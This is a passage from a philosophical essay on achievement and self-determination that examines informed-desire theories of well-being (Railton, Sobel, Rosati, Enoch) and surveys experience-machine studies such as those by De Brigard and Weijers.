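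I suspect that no single measure of achievement will do, because people who value achievement want different things. Someone may want to do what is hard for her, or what hardly anyone can do. Everyone can have the first at the same time, but the second depends on most other people being unable to do the same, so informed people who all wanted it couldn't all get it.

### Pointless and wicked feats

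Washing clothes with a washboard is hard work, and on Bradford's account it can be an achievement. Critics take this as a sign that she counts too many things as achievements. She answers that people bake bread, brew beer and do carpentry in their free time, even when they could easily buy something better. What they choose to do is some evidence of what they find worth doing for its own sake. Nobody has to wash clothes by hand, because other achievements, and many things besides achievement, are worth more.

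Bradford's threshold of intensity also excludes some pointless activities from being achievements. Rawls's grass-counting mathematician may never have to exert himself much at any moment, in which case his work is tedious rather than difficult. If he memorised the position of every blade, Bradford would presumably have to accept that as an achievement.

It is harder to accept that wicked feats are achievements. Bradford holds that a well-executed art theft is plainly an achievement, and sees no principled way to include it while excluding far worse crimes. This leaves open whether such achievements are valuable. She rejects the view that an achievement has value only if its product isn't bad, because an elaborate practical joke would then have none, which she finds prim. Instead, she holds that the thief's skill and effort keep their value, that the harm counts against the achievement, and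 that the combination of a good process and a bad product is a further evil. On this view, a terrible achievement can still be good overall. Von Kriegstein notes in his review that she had rejected earlier solutions for allowing almost the same thing.

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, avoid the problem by considering only achievements with good or neutral outcomes. They want to explain what gives a life meaning, and think it would be odd if success made a serial killer's life more meaningful. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it means we can't tell whether something is an achievement until we know whether its outcome was bad.

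According to Hirji, Simon Keller argued in 2004 that reaching a goal makes a person's life go better in one respect, even if the goal is irrational, immoral or self-destructive. In 2009 he added that the benefit grows with the effort the goal required. On this view, a burglar can gain something by pulling off a difficult burglary and still have a worse life for being a burglar. Raz thought that a burglar is no better off for acting autonomously, so he would probably find even that too generous.

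Goals make a poor test of how great an achievement is. Hirji points out that if they were the test, Judith would achieve more by giving up her ambition to write great poetry, since she would no longer fall short of her goal. But Hirji allows that goals may affect how much an achievement benefits a person, which is Keller's subject. An advantage of Keller's view is that an extrapolation procedure wouldn't have to decide whether a person's goals were worthy before helping her reach them. It would still have to decide which goals were hers. If the mathematician would give up counting grass after idealised reflection, it isn't obvious whether helping him finish would benefit him.

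### When nothing needs doing

Bradford's utopia of buttons has a predecessor in Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978), a philosophical dialogue about games. Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could get the ball into the hole more efficiently by carrying it there, but she accepts rules against this just so that she can play golf. Suits imagined a world in which machines meet every need, and argued that playing games would be what remained for people to do.

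Thomas Hurka used Suits's definition in *Games and the Good* (2006) to explain why games are worth playing. If doing difficult things is good, then a good game is good because it is difficult. A player who accepts the rules because they make the game difficult also loves a good thing for the feature that makes it good, and Hurka counts that as a further good. The game's goal can be trivial. On this view, a machine that could get a golf ball into any hole would not make golf less worth playing, because golfers already choose not to use easier methods.

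Suits was less comfortable with the prospect than this suggests. Near the end of the book the Grasshopper has a vision in which the inhabitants of utopia realise they are only playing games, and conclude that such lives are hardly worth living. Games give them the difficulty they wanted, but they also want it to matter whether they succeed. So they persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than houses made by computers, and that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again.

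Yudkowsky wrote about both wants in a series of essays on what he called fun theory, posted in December 2008 and January 2009. In *High Challenge* he considers the prediction that machines will do all the work while people play computer games. He observes that the games people buy take effort, and that a game that played itself would be no improvement. In *Amputation of Destiny* he discusses Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a rich and peaceful society that machines called Minds effectively run. People there can have all the challenge they like, but Yudkowsky complains that the Minds outclass them so completely that they are no longer the main characters in their own civilisation.

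In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes two degrees of redundancy. With shallow redundancy, machines do the paid work and people fill their time with other things. With deep redundancy, many of those other things lose their point too. For instance, nobody would need to run to stay healthy if a drug had the same effects. Bostrom thinks some purposes could remain, or that people could create them. A person might adopt a goal that only her own effort could meet. Someone else might also want something from her in particular, which no machine could supply.

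Danaher and Nyholm study a more immediate version of the problem, in ordinary workplaces. They judge an achievement by the value of what it produces, the person's causal part in producing it, how much effort, time and stress it took, and how voluntary it was. Automation can lower the first three even for workers who keep their jobs, and Danaher and Nyholm call the resulting loss an achievement gap. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm may run all day, but she hasn't done the thinking. Even the programmers of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, didn't choose its moves.

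*Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply to Danaher and Nyholm, accepts that automation threatens achievement at work but argues that their claim about achievement gaps rests on several ambiguities. Some achievements could disappear without people having fewer overall, since a worker may find harder and better things to do once a machine takes over the dull tasks. Danaher and Nyholm doubt that most workers will get that chance. They consider giving people more autonomy as compensation. Someone whose job is stapling paper would then direct her own work but still achieve almost nothing by it, and they remark that autonomy may not mean much to her.

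Lee Sedol retired in 2019, saying that because of AI he could no longer be at the top even if he became number one. Beating a human champion was as hard as ever, so neither Bradford nor Hurka could say that Go had become less worth playing, and nor could Dunkle, who measures difficulty against other people. Lee apparently wanted to be the best player, human or machine, and the difficulty of his wins could not make him that.

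### The helicopter and the cure

A mountaineer who turns down a free helicopter ride to a summit loses nothing, because the aim was to climb there and that is still possible. Suppose instead that a medical researcher learns, after ten years of work on a disease, that a laboratory abroad has found the cure. She could also carry on, by refusing to read the results and working out the cure herself. This would take as much effort and competence as before, so on Bradford's account the essential value of her achievement would be the same. But she would be accepting an unnecessary obstacle for the sake of the activity, as a golfer does, and no patient would recover because of her. A pill that gave her the joy of discovery would not change that either.

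She may be miserable for a week, but it would be monstrous of her to wish that the other laboratory had failed. If she is a decent person, she wanted to help end the disease given that people had it, and she can want this for its own sake without wanting anyone to be ill. I expect this desire to survive idealised reflection. A procedure that left some diseases uncured so that she could satisfy it would badly misrepresent what she wanted.

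Some achievements, such as cures, rescues and famine relief, depend on a real need and disappear when the need does. Scientific discovery requires only an unanswered question, and nobody has to suffer for it to be possible, but a machine that answered every question would end it too. Climbing, chess, baking and playing the violin don't depend on a need. They can last as long as people are willing to forgo an easier way of getting the result, or care more about doing the activity than about having it done. Other achievements depend on a need that only one person can meet, as when a daughter wants her own father to teach her to swim. These can survive abundance as long as people still care who meets the need.

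Whether the house is like the cure or the climb depends on why the woman is building it. If her family has no shelter and there is no contractor for a hundred miles, building it meets a need, and she should be glad when a contractor turns up. If she wants to have built the house she lives in, letting the contractor build it would defeat her purpose, as taking a helicopter to the summit would defeat a climber's.

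## Theories of the idealised self and what it would want

Ruth fits kitchens for a large firm and wants to start her own business. She would choose the jobs, draw the plans and answer only to her customers. Her wish combines self-determination with achievement, but she formed it without knowing how many evenings she would spend chasing unpaid invoices. She also hasn't noticed how often she imagines telling her father, who always said she couldn't manage by herself.

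Several philosophers have tried to say what a person would want if she were better informed, and why this should matter to her as she actually is. Loeb (1995) finds two intuitions behind their theories. The first is that a person's good should be connected to what can move her. The second is that the motives she would have if she understood the facts are better than the ones she has now.

### One wish and four procedures

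Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), asked which desires would survive a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they bear on what she wants, without praise or scolding from others and without using words like "worthwhile". Brandt thought that people acquire many desires by association and that repeated exposure to facts can wear these desires away. Ruth would picture the invoices, and her father shrugging at the news, each time the idea of the firm excited her. If she wanted the firm only to impress him, the desire should weaken. If it remains, Brandt would call it rational. But an obsession that no fact can shift would also remain, so surviving the process is, by itself, only a weak reason to endorse a desire.

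David Lewis (1989) relied on imagination rather than repetition. On his account, to value something is to want to want it, and a thing is a value if we would value it after imagining it as fully as possible. Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that Lewis requires perfectly accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every truth. Ruth would imagine whole working weeks in the firm and then ask whether she wants to want it. She might lose her wish for the firm through Brandt's process and then, after imagining the firm as Lewis requires, want that wish back.

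According to Peter Railton (1986), what is good for a person is what an ideal version of that person would want the actual one to want. Rosati (1995) calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts. The ideal Ruth would have full and vivid information about herself and her circumstances, and would make no mistakes about means and ends. She might want the actual Ruth to start the firm, to wait five years, or to stop thinking about it.

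Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) concerns reasons for action rather than well-being. On his view, Ruth has reason to do what her fully rational self would want her to do in her actual circumstances. Being fully rational includes having the facts right and making one's desires more coherent. Smith also claims that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. He can count Ruth's tastes and savings among her circumstances, so his claim doesn't mean that everyone should start a kitchen firm. But if fully rational people would still disagree about what to do in exactly Ruth's position, Smith would conclude that there is no fact about what she has reason to do.

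Smith's view relies heavily on convergence. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of a machine that cares only about making paperclips. It would keep making them after hearing every moral argument, without having made any error. Smith could reply that a mind with such an arbitrary aim isn't fully rational in his sense, but he would then have to show that rationality rules out that aim. The claim that human beings would converge is more modest and partly empirical.

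### An adviser with nothing to find out

By separating the adviser from the person advised, Railton solves a problem that is especially serious for achievement. The LessWrong contributor crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film. It would be good for her to look up when it starts, but her fully informed self has no wish to look it up because it already knows. If her good were whatever her informed self wants for itself, looking up the time would not be good for her.

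A fully informed mathematician would have no theorem left to prove. A fully informed Ruth would know which supplier will go bankrupt and what each customer is prepared to pay, so running the firm would leave her nothing to work out. If we asked what these people want for themselves, we would rule out discovery, and much other achievement, before considering whether it was good. Railton's adviser, however, can want her less informed counterpart to discover things even if she has nothing left to discover herself.

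The adviser must then be careful about what she reveals. If she wants the mathematician to find a proof, handing it over defeats the purpose. She might tell Ruth that a certain varnish is poisonous but let her learn for herself how to price a job. An adviser who wanted Ruth to direct her own life might also prefer that Ruth make some decisions without advice. So what the ideal self wants for a person can differ from what it should tell her.

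Railton's wording causes a problem if the adviser is a hedonist who knows that Ruth will get more pleasure from the firm when she isn't running it for pleasure. This adviser would want Ruth to want the firm for its own sake. Railton's formula would count that want in favour of the firm, although the adviser herself values achievement only as a means to pleasure. Rosati notes that these theories need refining in any case, because not everything an informed person might want herself to want is part of her own good. For the endorsement test, we would also have to ask whether the adviser would still favour the firm if a dull job gave Ruth as much pleasure.

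The adviser may also no longer see why anyone would want to do difficult things. Murphy (1999) quotes David Sobel's claim that the limits that full-information theories remove are fundamental to how people come to value things at all. Ruth is proud of a well-fitted corner because fitting it was hard and she could have got it wrong. An adviser who never gets anything wrong might find this pride as quaint as an adult's pride in tying her shoelaces. Railton's best reply is that the adviser asks what to want assuming she will be in Ruth's position, with Ruth's limits. Parents do something similar when they let a child struggle with a shoelace. But parents were once children, and it is less clear how an adviser who knows everything would remember what it was like not to know.

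### Could anyone be so well informed?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach was unworkable. One of his examples is a first kiss. An adviser who experienced every first kiss a person could have would already have kissed many people by the later ones, and so wouldn't know what they would be like for a beginner. Ruth's adviser would have the same trouble with first businesses, because part of what it is like to open one is having no idea whether it will work.

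Perhaps the adviser could live through one life, forget it, live through the next, and remember them all at the end. Sobel replied that suddenly remembering a life may be quite unlike having lived it, and that the process might drive the adviser mad. He also pointed out that a person's outlook changes with age, so Ruth has many advisers, who may disagree. Finally, an adviser used to perfection might decide that her limited counterpart would be better off dead, just as we might judge our own lives after a severe brain injury by comparing them with what we had before.

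In reply, crazy88 and their co-author adapt an idea of Nick Bostrom's and suggest a parliament of several versions of Ruth, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, who vote and bargain. One member might have run a firm for thirty years, and another might have lost her house in her first year of running one. No member has to live every life, so nobody needs amnesia, and voting lets the advisers settle their disagreements. The co-authors admit that no member could compare her life with all the others, that a badly chosen parliament might be full of mad members, and that the worry about being better off dead may remain.

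They also argue that the difficulty of the task depends on what the adviser is for. A theory that defines Ruth's good must give a plausible answer in every case, whereas a method for finding out about her good only has to be accurate enough to be useful. This is a fair defence of extrapolation procedures, though it assumes that there are facts about her good for the method to find. Sobel himself wrote in 2009 that informed-desire accounts were still the most plausible theories of well-being, despite objections he took seriously.

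David Velleman's 1988 criticism of Brandt is that facts affect what we want only when we represent them in some form, and that different forms have different effects. Ruth could read the failure rate of new firms as a percentage, or watch a film about a family whose firm failed, and neither is the neutral way to take in the fact. This problem remains however much the adviser knows. One response is to present the facts in many forms and see which wants survive in all of them. This would at least show which wants depend on the presentation, though someone must still decide which forms are fair.

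Rosati raises two further objections, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. One is that a person may not care what her adviser wants. For example, someone who freely points out her friends' faults may not know how much it hurts them. Her adviser must feel for the friends to understand the hurt, but she may be unmoved. Norlin compares this to a woman who hates chocolate, who doesn't have to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary self obsessed with chocolate wants her to.

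Sobel has a good answer for milder cases. Parents who say "try it, you might like it" are appealing to the child's own tastes, including undiscovered ones. Sarch (2010) goes further and rejects the assumption that a thing can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it. That answers Rosati, but it abandons one of the intuitions that made informed desires attractive. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, suggests counting a person's ideals among her motives. If Ruth already admires self-reliant people, an adviser who wants more independence for her isn't imposing a taste foreign to her.

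Rosati's other objection is that the adviser may be impossible. To appreciate both a life of sympathy for others and a life of resolute insensitivity, she would have to be a different sort of person for each, and might have no settled character to choose with. The same difficulty arises if running a business would make Ruth harder on people, because how the work seems to her will depend on whether she has already become hard. Norlin answers that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very difficult to imagine. He adds that her objections don't apply to theories that ask what a person would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing. This weaker standard seems better suited to achievement, since it leaves some things for Ruth to find out.

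### Why idealise?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asked what entitles a desire theorist to prefer informed desires to actual ones. Checking a watch's battery makes sense because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. An objective list theorist can treat informed desires as better evidence of what is good for someone, but a desire theorist holds that desires determine what is good, so there is no independent fact for informed desires to be better evidence of. Enoch suspected that desire theorists had added idealisation only to avoid the embarrassing results of using actual desires.

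Sobel replies with the example of a test to find someone's favourite ice cream. The taster cleanses her palate between flavours and tries them in different orders, so that she learns what each one is really like. The person running the test needn't believe that a correct favourite exists independently of her tastes. Similarly, if Ruth imagines a firm in which customers always pay, there is a sense in which she doesn't want the firm she would actually get. With better information, her desire would be a response to that firm. Enoch concedes that his objection does not defeat theorists who openly set out to revise our ordinary thinking about value, and Sobel points out that many of the main idealisers did this. Enoch later answered Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

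Sobel's reply justifies giving Ruth accurate information about her options, but it justifies making her calmer, more sympathetic or more consistent only if those changes help her understand the options. Yudkowsky's proposal refers to what people would want if they were "more the people we wished we were", a change that needs a different justification.

The forecast must also cover more than experience. Suppose that in one future customers recommend Ruth because her kitchens are good, and in another her father secretly pays them to. She never finds out, and both futures feel the same to her. If her informed self learned only what each would feel like, she could have no reason to prefer the real success. Sobel asks for accurate understanding of experience "and otherwise", so his account can include the secret payments. Lewis's imaginative acquaintance should include them too, or it will be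 biased towards hedonism.

### Who chooses the procedure?

Even if Ruth knew exactly what each choice would be like, she might still feel torn, because full information does not settle how to weigh independence against evenings with her children. The procedure must therefore include a rule for how she should resolve the conflict, and somebody must choose that rule.

If Ruth chooses the idealising procedure as she is now, she could choose wrongly. If her idealised self chooses it, the reasoning is circular, because producing that self already requires a procedure. It isn't enough that a procedure would produce a Ruth who approves of it, because successful brainwashing would do that too. Arbital's account faces the same difficulty. It relies on conditions that people would endorse for telling valid arguments from ones that merely change their minds, but it isn't clear which version of those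 people should do the endorsing.

A sensible reply is to start with changes that hardly anyone would dispute, such as more sleep and fewer false beliefs, and let each improved version of Ruth approve the next change, so no one has to define the perfect procedure in advance. But a person can approve every change in a long series and still become someone she would have refused to become at the outset.

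The outcome may also be indeterminate. Ruth might end up with different values depending on whether she read the memoirs of successful founders before or after those of bankrupt ones. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist describes someone who would prefer to be single if he married and married if he stayed single. Ruth could be like this about self-employment, in which case her preferences wouldn't give a stable answer however well she understood both lives.

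We can tolerate some indeterminacy, just as we can say that some men are bald without knowing exactly how few hairs make a man bald. If every plausible version of Ruth wants a real say over her work, but they disagree about the firm, then her desire for self-determination has survived and her desire for the firm hasn't. How much disagreement we should tolerate depends on how we plan to use the result.

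The remaining worry is that idealisation encourages passivity. Suppose Ruth believes she should do whatever her fully informed self would do, and then becomes fully informed. Her belief now implies only that she should do whatever she would do, and with no more facts to learn, she has to make up her mind. If her idealised self must make a choice that no fact settles, the actual Ruth might wonder why she can't make some of these choices herself.

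Not every theory leads to this loop, because desires can arise without our asking what we ought to desire. The actual Ruth can also listen carefully to the adviser without promising to obey. This matters if she values self-determination, because following an ideal self's orders on everything would leave her very little to decide for herself.

### Could idealisation erase its own authority?

A fully informed Ruth might stop caring about running her own life and want an expert to do it. Someone might argue that this result undermines the reason to follow it. Ruth needn't live by the preferences of a well-informed stranger, so her idealised preferences must matter because they are hers. Robert Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes a similar intuition, that the standards for judging a life must not be completely alien to the person living it. If Ruth's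 idealised preferences matter because a person should direct her life by her own judgement, then she loses that reason to follow them once idealisation removes this value.

But what is good for Ruth could depend on her wants even if it didn't matter who made the decisions. Similarly, which food tastes good to her depends on her palate, but it doesn't follow that she should do the cooking. A desire theorist needs only that her good depends on her wants. An objective list theorist needs even less, since he can trust the informed Ruth as he would a good doctor, because she is a reliable judge of what is good for her.

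Suppose, though, that the procedure does get its authority from self-determination. Ruth could still use that authority to give some of it up, as a king does when he abdicates. She might conclude that directing her own life matters less than she thought, or matters only as a means. It is more puzzling if she concludes that self-determination never gave her preferences any authority, because then the procedure gives that conclusion no authority either. But discrediting the procedure wouldn't show that self-determination has final value.

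The argument supports some caution about how a procedure reaches its result. If the procedure changes Ruth's mind by bypassing her judgement, as the dean's brainwashers did to Beth, the result doesn't have her authority. Anyone who wants to hand her life to an expert on the grounds that she would have chosen this should presumably ask the actual Ruth first.

### Wants that evolved as means

Another argument against both values is based on their evolutionary origin. Animals that controlled their surroundings and kept trying when food was hard to get left more offspring, so natural selection gave their descendants a taste for control and effort. Since these were only means to survival and reproduction, people who understand this should stop wanting them for their own sake, just as Ruth might lose interest in the firm if she realised that she only wanted to impress her father.

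The comparison with her father is misleading because Ruth aims to impress him, whether or not she has noticed it, but she probably doesn't aim to spread her genes. Parents love their children partly because ancestors who did so left more descendants. But they don't love their children as a means to having descendants, and learning some biology doesn't usually end their love. Arbital's entry says that natural selection has no power to justify anything. If so, the fact that selection favoured a desire as a means doesn't show that the person should treat what they desire as a means.

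Sharon Street published a more careful evolutionary argument in 2006, aimed at people who think that facts about value are independent of our attitudes. Applied here, the argument would be that selection would have made people approve of control and effort whether or not they were good, so this approval is poor evidence that they are good. This is a problem for objective list theorists who rely on such judgements. It is much less of a problem for those who think that informed wants make things good, because on that view there are no independent facts about value that people's wants could fail to match.

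If having evolved as a means discredits the desire for control, it equally discredits the desire for pleasure, so a hedonist who uses this argument has to explain why pleasure is an exception. Pleasure led animals to eat and mate, and pain kept them away from fire. Selection would have made us welcome pleasure and hate pain whether or not pleasure was good and pain was bad.

The hedonist's best answer is that we learn pain is bad directly, by feeling it, as when we touch a hot stove, and so don't have to rely on an evolved hunch. A defender of achievement could say the same about finishing a hard job, but less convincingly, since what she knows directly may be only the satisfaction. So the claim that pleasure is good could turn out to be better supported than the claim that achievement is. That advantage would come from what we learn by feeling pleasure and pain, however, and the hedonist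 would still have to answer the suspicion that natural selection made pain seem bad.

Evolutionary history might be more useful for correcting how strong a desire is. People may crave sugar partly because it was scarce for their ancestors, and knowing this can help someone see that she eats too much of it. If Ruth has ten employees and still insists on checking every hinge, she might suspect that her desire for control no longer suits her situation. She could check fewer hinges and still want to run the firm.

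### What needs evidence about people

Philosophical argument can show that Railton's adviser must be able to value Ruth's discoveries even though the adviser has none to make, and that a want can pass his test for purely hedonistic reasons. But it can't settle whether a real Ruth would still want her firm after a year of vividly imagining the invoices, or whether she would change her mind if she learned things in a different order. Norlin likewise treats it as an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their advisers wanted for them.

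Mill held that people who are well acquainted with two options are the best judges between them, and Sobel regards this view as an ancestor of full-information theories. No one is fully informed, but researchers could follow Mill's approach by interviewing people who have worked both for themselves and for someone else. The answers would need careful interpretation, because founders whose firms failed know different things from founders whose firms succeeded, and both groups may have learned to like the situation they ended up in.

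## The experience machine as argument and as experiment

Nobody has lived in an experience machine, so philosophers can't use Mill's method of asking people who know both options, and have had to ask people to imagine it instead. Nozick asked whether you would plug in, first in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and again in *The Examined Life* (1989). In the earlier version, neuropsychologists float you in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and you come out every two years to choose your next experiences, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. In the later version, friendly beings from another galaxy supply the machine, and you enter for the rest of your life and forget that you entered. Everyone else may enter too, so nobody needs you outside.

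Nozick thought that most people wouldn't plug into the machine, and Kraut (2024) reads him as also claiming that they shouldn't. For decades, many philosophers treated this as a refutation of hedonism. Roger Crisp, a prominent hedonist, writes in the New Statesman (2025) that Nozick "apparently shows that hedonism is rubbish", though "apparently" suggests that Crisp isn't convinced. Since about 2010, several philosophers have tested the thought experiment on students and online workers, and the results don't fully support either side.

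### Doing, being and reality

Nozick gave three reasons for staying out of the experience machine. We want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind nor witty. We also want contact with a reality that people didn't make.

Ruth, who wants to start a kitchen firm, could have one of these wants without the others. If she wants to fit good kitchens, the machine can't satisfy her want because there are no real kitchens in it. If she wants to be a self-reliant person, it can't satisfy that either, because she would be relying on the tank. If she only wants contact with reality, she could give up the firm and lie on a real beach. Her want for achievement does require that she actually do something, not just experience doing it. But she could want contact with reality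 without wanting to do anything difficult.

Nozick also imagined a transformation machine, which would turn Ruth into whatever sort of person she wanted to be, and a result machine, which would produce in the world any result she could have produced. With the result machine, real customers would cook in excellent kitchens and Ruth would believe nothing false, but she would not have fitted any of the kitchens. Nozick suggested that we want to live our own lives in contact with reality, and that no machine can do this for us. The result machine is a better test of whether people value achievement than the experience machine, but experimenters have concentrated on the latter.

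### From a refusal to a theory of value

Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out what may be the best version of the argument against hedonism. Leaving out its premises about method, it goes like this:

1. Felt from the inside, life in the machine would be much better than life in reality.
2. When told to ignore their responsibilities to others, the vast majority of reasonable people say they prefer reality.
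3. The best explanation of this preference is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of its mattering to them in this way is that reality has final value for a person.
5. If hedonism is true, only pleasure and pain, as felt from the inside, have final value or disvalue for a person.

If all five premises are true, it is reasonable to reject hedonism. Nozick stipulates the first, and the fifth defines the sort of hedonism in question. The second is a claim about what people say, so a survey can test it. Hedonists usually attack the third and fourth by offering other explanations.

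The fourth premise matters because people can care about things that do them no good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* draws a comparison with wealth, which most people value, although someone who doesn't need not be mistaken. The endorsement test concerns only what informed people want, so it doesn't need this premise. But the people in the second premise would have to answer after idealised reflection, and the third premise would have to mention self-determination or achievement rather than reality in general.

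### What sort of machine?

The standard case leaves out details that could change a sensible person's answer. It doesn't specify whether other real people share the simulated world, whether Ruth could try the machine first, or what her life would be like if she stayed out. It also doesn't specify whether she is wrong about the simulated world as well as the real one. For example, she might believe that her simulated bank account is full when it is empty.

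Her self-determination in the machine depends on whether her choices there make any difference. Suppose she has programmed a prosperous year in advance. When she seems to choose between two suppliers, the program already fixes which one she will pick and how well it will turn out. Nozick's 1989 machine has a random setting for people who want uncertainty, but randomness wouldn't give her any more control.

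Suppose instead that the machine gives her a simulated town and leaves the rest to her. She could price a job badly and go bankrupt. She would be directing her life there, and she might gain real skill at running a business even though the kitchens weren't real. If another user shared the machine, they could play real games of chess. Someone could therefore refuse Nozick's machine and happily enter this one, because she objected to the script and not to the lack of contact with reality.

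The machine also has to interfere with her mind. The Internet Encyclopedia describes Christopher Belshaw's worry that an ordinary person who suddenly rivalled Proust as a novelist would find it odd. To stop her noticing, the machine might have to change her so much that she was no longer the same person. Ben Bramble similarly feared that plugging in might amount to dying. Even if the case stipulates that she survives, a machine that keeps her from thinking clearly about her own talents takes away some of her self-determination.

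### A pill and a puppet master

Yudkowsky once met a futurist, Greg Stock, who predicted that pills would replace the joy of scientific discovery. When Yudkowsky said he wouldn't take them, Stock answered that they would be far more fun than doing the science. Yudkowsky replied that in that case he would make sure never to take them.

The pill is a cleaner test of achievement than the machine, because the person who takes it can keep her friends, her laboratory and most of her true beliefs, and lacks only the discovery. Yudkowsky thinks the full value of a discovery requires both a real discovery and somebody who takes joy in it, though he doesn't conclude that the joy alone is worthless. However, a person might refuse the pill because she wants to know the answer, which she could learn by reading someone else's paper. Her refusal shows that she wants the achievement only if she wants to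 find the answer herself.

Yudkowsky also says he cares whether people reach a good future by their own efforts. A hidden puppet master could change how he valued an outcome, even if everything else stayed the same and the people never found out.

A puppet master can take away self-determination and leave a good deal of achievement. Ruth's firm could be real, her customers satisfied and her kitchens fitted with great skill, while somebody secretly adjusted her thinking at every important decision so that she reached the conclusion he had picked. Her work would still be difficult and she would still do it well, so if we think something has gone wrong, it is probably that somebody else is running her life. Yudkowsky had presumably thought about such cases for longer than a student filling in a survey does, but he is one person, and hedonists' explanations for other people's refusals may apply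 to him too.

### People who are already plugged in

One explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes an experiment in which researchers randomly gave students a mug or a chocolate bar, then offered to swap it for the other. Only about one in ten swapped. If students had kept whichever they liked better, about half should have swapped. In another study, electricity customers chose between six combinations of price and reliability. Most picked the one the researchers had labelled as their current service, whether it was expensive and reliable or cheap and unreliable.

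Nozick asks people to give up the life they know, so their refusals could be due to this bias. In a 2010 study, Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice. According to the Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked undergraduates with no background in philosophy to imagine being told that, because of a mistake, they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine and could now be unplugged. He used three versions, with 24 students for each. When students were told nothing about their real lives, 54 per cent chose to leave the machine. When they were told they were really in a maximum security prison, 13 per cent chose to leave. When they were told they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, 50 per cent did.

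The Monaco result is awkward for Nozick, because leaving offered reality and, presumably, more pleasure, but half the students stayed. The neutral result is awkward for a hedonist, because the students who chose to leave had no particular reason to expect more pleasure outside and would have had to abandon everything familiar, though some may have chosen to leave out of curiosity. The prison result is less informative, since someone can value reality very highly and still not want to live in a cell. The Internet Encyclopedia gives only the prison figure for De Brigard's experiment, which makes the reversal look much more complete than it was.

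The samples were also tiny. The neutral and Monaco groups differ by a single student, and an even split among 24 people is compatible with a true figure between about 30 and 70 per cent. De Brigard also didn't ask his students Nozick's original question, so we can't tell exactly how much the reversal changed their answers. The main finding does seem repeatable. FORRT's *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records that Cova and colleagues replicated it in 2018.

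Basil Smith argued in 2011 that the students who chose to stay might not be biased, because leaving the machine means losing your family and friends and starting again among strangers, which it is reasonable to want to avoid. Smith surveyed a more varied group in two countries. When his version stressed that they would have to start a new life, 71 per cent chose to stay in the machine. In a fourth version of De Brigard's scenario, which said that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, 59 per cent had chosen to stay.

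Smith's explanation is plausible, but it depends on whether other users share the machine, which is one of the missing details. If they do, a student who leaves it abandons real friends. If she is alone in it, staying preserves only the experience of having friends, and people's willingness to give up reality for that experience would support hedonism.

### Removing the biases one at a time

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tried to find out how much each distraction contributed. In 2012 he gave first-year philosophy and marketing students paper surveys, each with one of seven versions of the case. Of the 79 who read Nozick's version, 66 refused the machine and the other 16 per cent accepted. About a third of those who refused gave reasons that ignored the rules of the case, and some said they had responsibilities to others. About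 a tenth gave reasons that Weijers classed as overactive imagination, such as that the machine seemed scary or unnatural. Dismissing "unnatural" in this way is a little unfair, because the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's reasons for refusing it.

A version with fewer irrelevant features raised the share choosing the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking what would be best for a stranger called Boris, rather than for oneself, added 12 more. In the last version, Boris had already spent half his life in a machine without knowing it, and had enjoyed himself much more there. This added another 12 points, so that 42 of 77 students (54.5 per cent) thought Boris should choose the machine. Weijers concluded that this last version gives no strong evidence for or against theories such as hedonism.

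He asked about a stranger because he thought people are more rational about lives they are detached from. Perhaps they are, but they also know less about what a stranger wants. A marathon runner might refuse a lift to the finishing line and still offer one to a limping stranger, without believing that finishing on foot is worthless. Part of the shift could come from people leaving out their own commitments, which a test of self-determination or achievement needs to include.

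A change in Weijers's wording comes closest to testing self-determination directly. In a 2011 round of the survey, he told students that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions and faced tough situations, such as striving for their goals. In 2012 he said that it only felt as if they did. Weijers reports that the wording of the versions about Boris was otherwise identical. In the version where Boris had already spent half his life in a machine, 75 of 124 students (about 60 per cent) chose the machine for him when it allowed real decisions, compared with the 54.5 per cent already mentioned when the decisions were only apparent. The gap was about the same size in the other version about Boris.

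Support for the machine fell by only about six points when it no longer allowed people to decide for themselves, and with such small samples that gap could easily be due to chance. If these students cared about self-determination above everything else, we would expect a bigger drop. But Weijers wasn't trying to measure this, and many students may have skimmed over one phrase in a long story. The phrase also mentioned striving for goals, so it combined self-determination with achievement.

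### Pills and free reality

Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared the machine with less drastic ways of getting pleasure in *Nozick's experience machine*. The Internet Encyclopedia reports that 29 per cent accepted the machine and 53 per cent accepted an experience pill. Ruth could take the pill, feel wonderful, and still choose her own jobs and fit real kitchens. Someone who accepts the pill but refuses the machine may therefore be protecting her self-determination, her achievements or both. She may also find the pill less frightening because pills are more familiar.

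Nearly half refused the pill even though it left them in the real world. They may have wanted feelings that suited their circumstances, and someone blissful at a funeral does seem to be missing something. Hindriks and Douven also offered people a pill that would improve their overall functioning. This offer differs because Ruth could use such a pill to run her firm better, and the results would be real.

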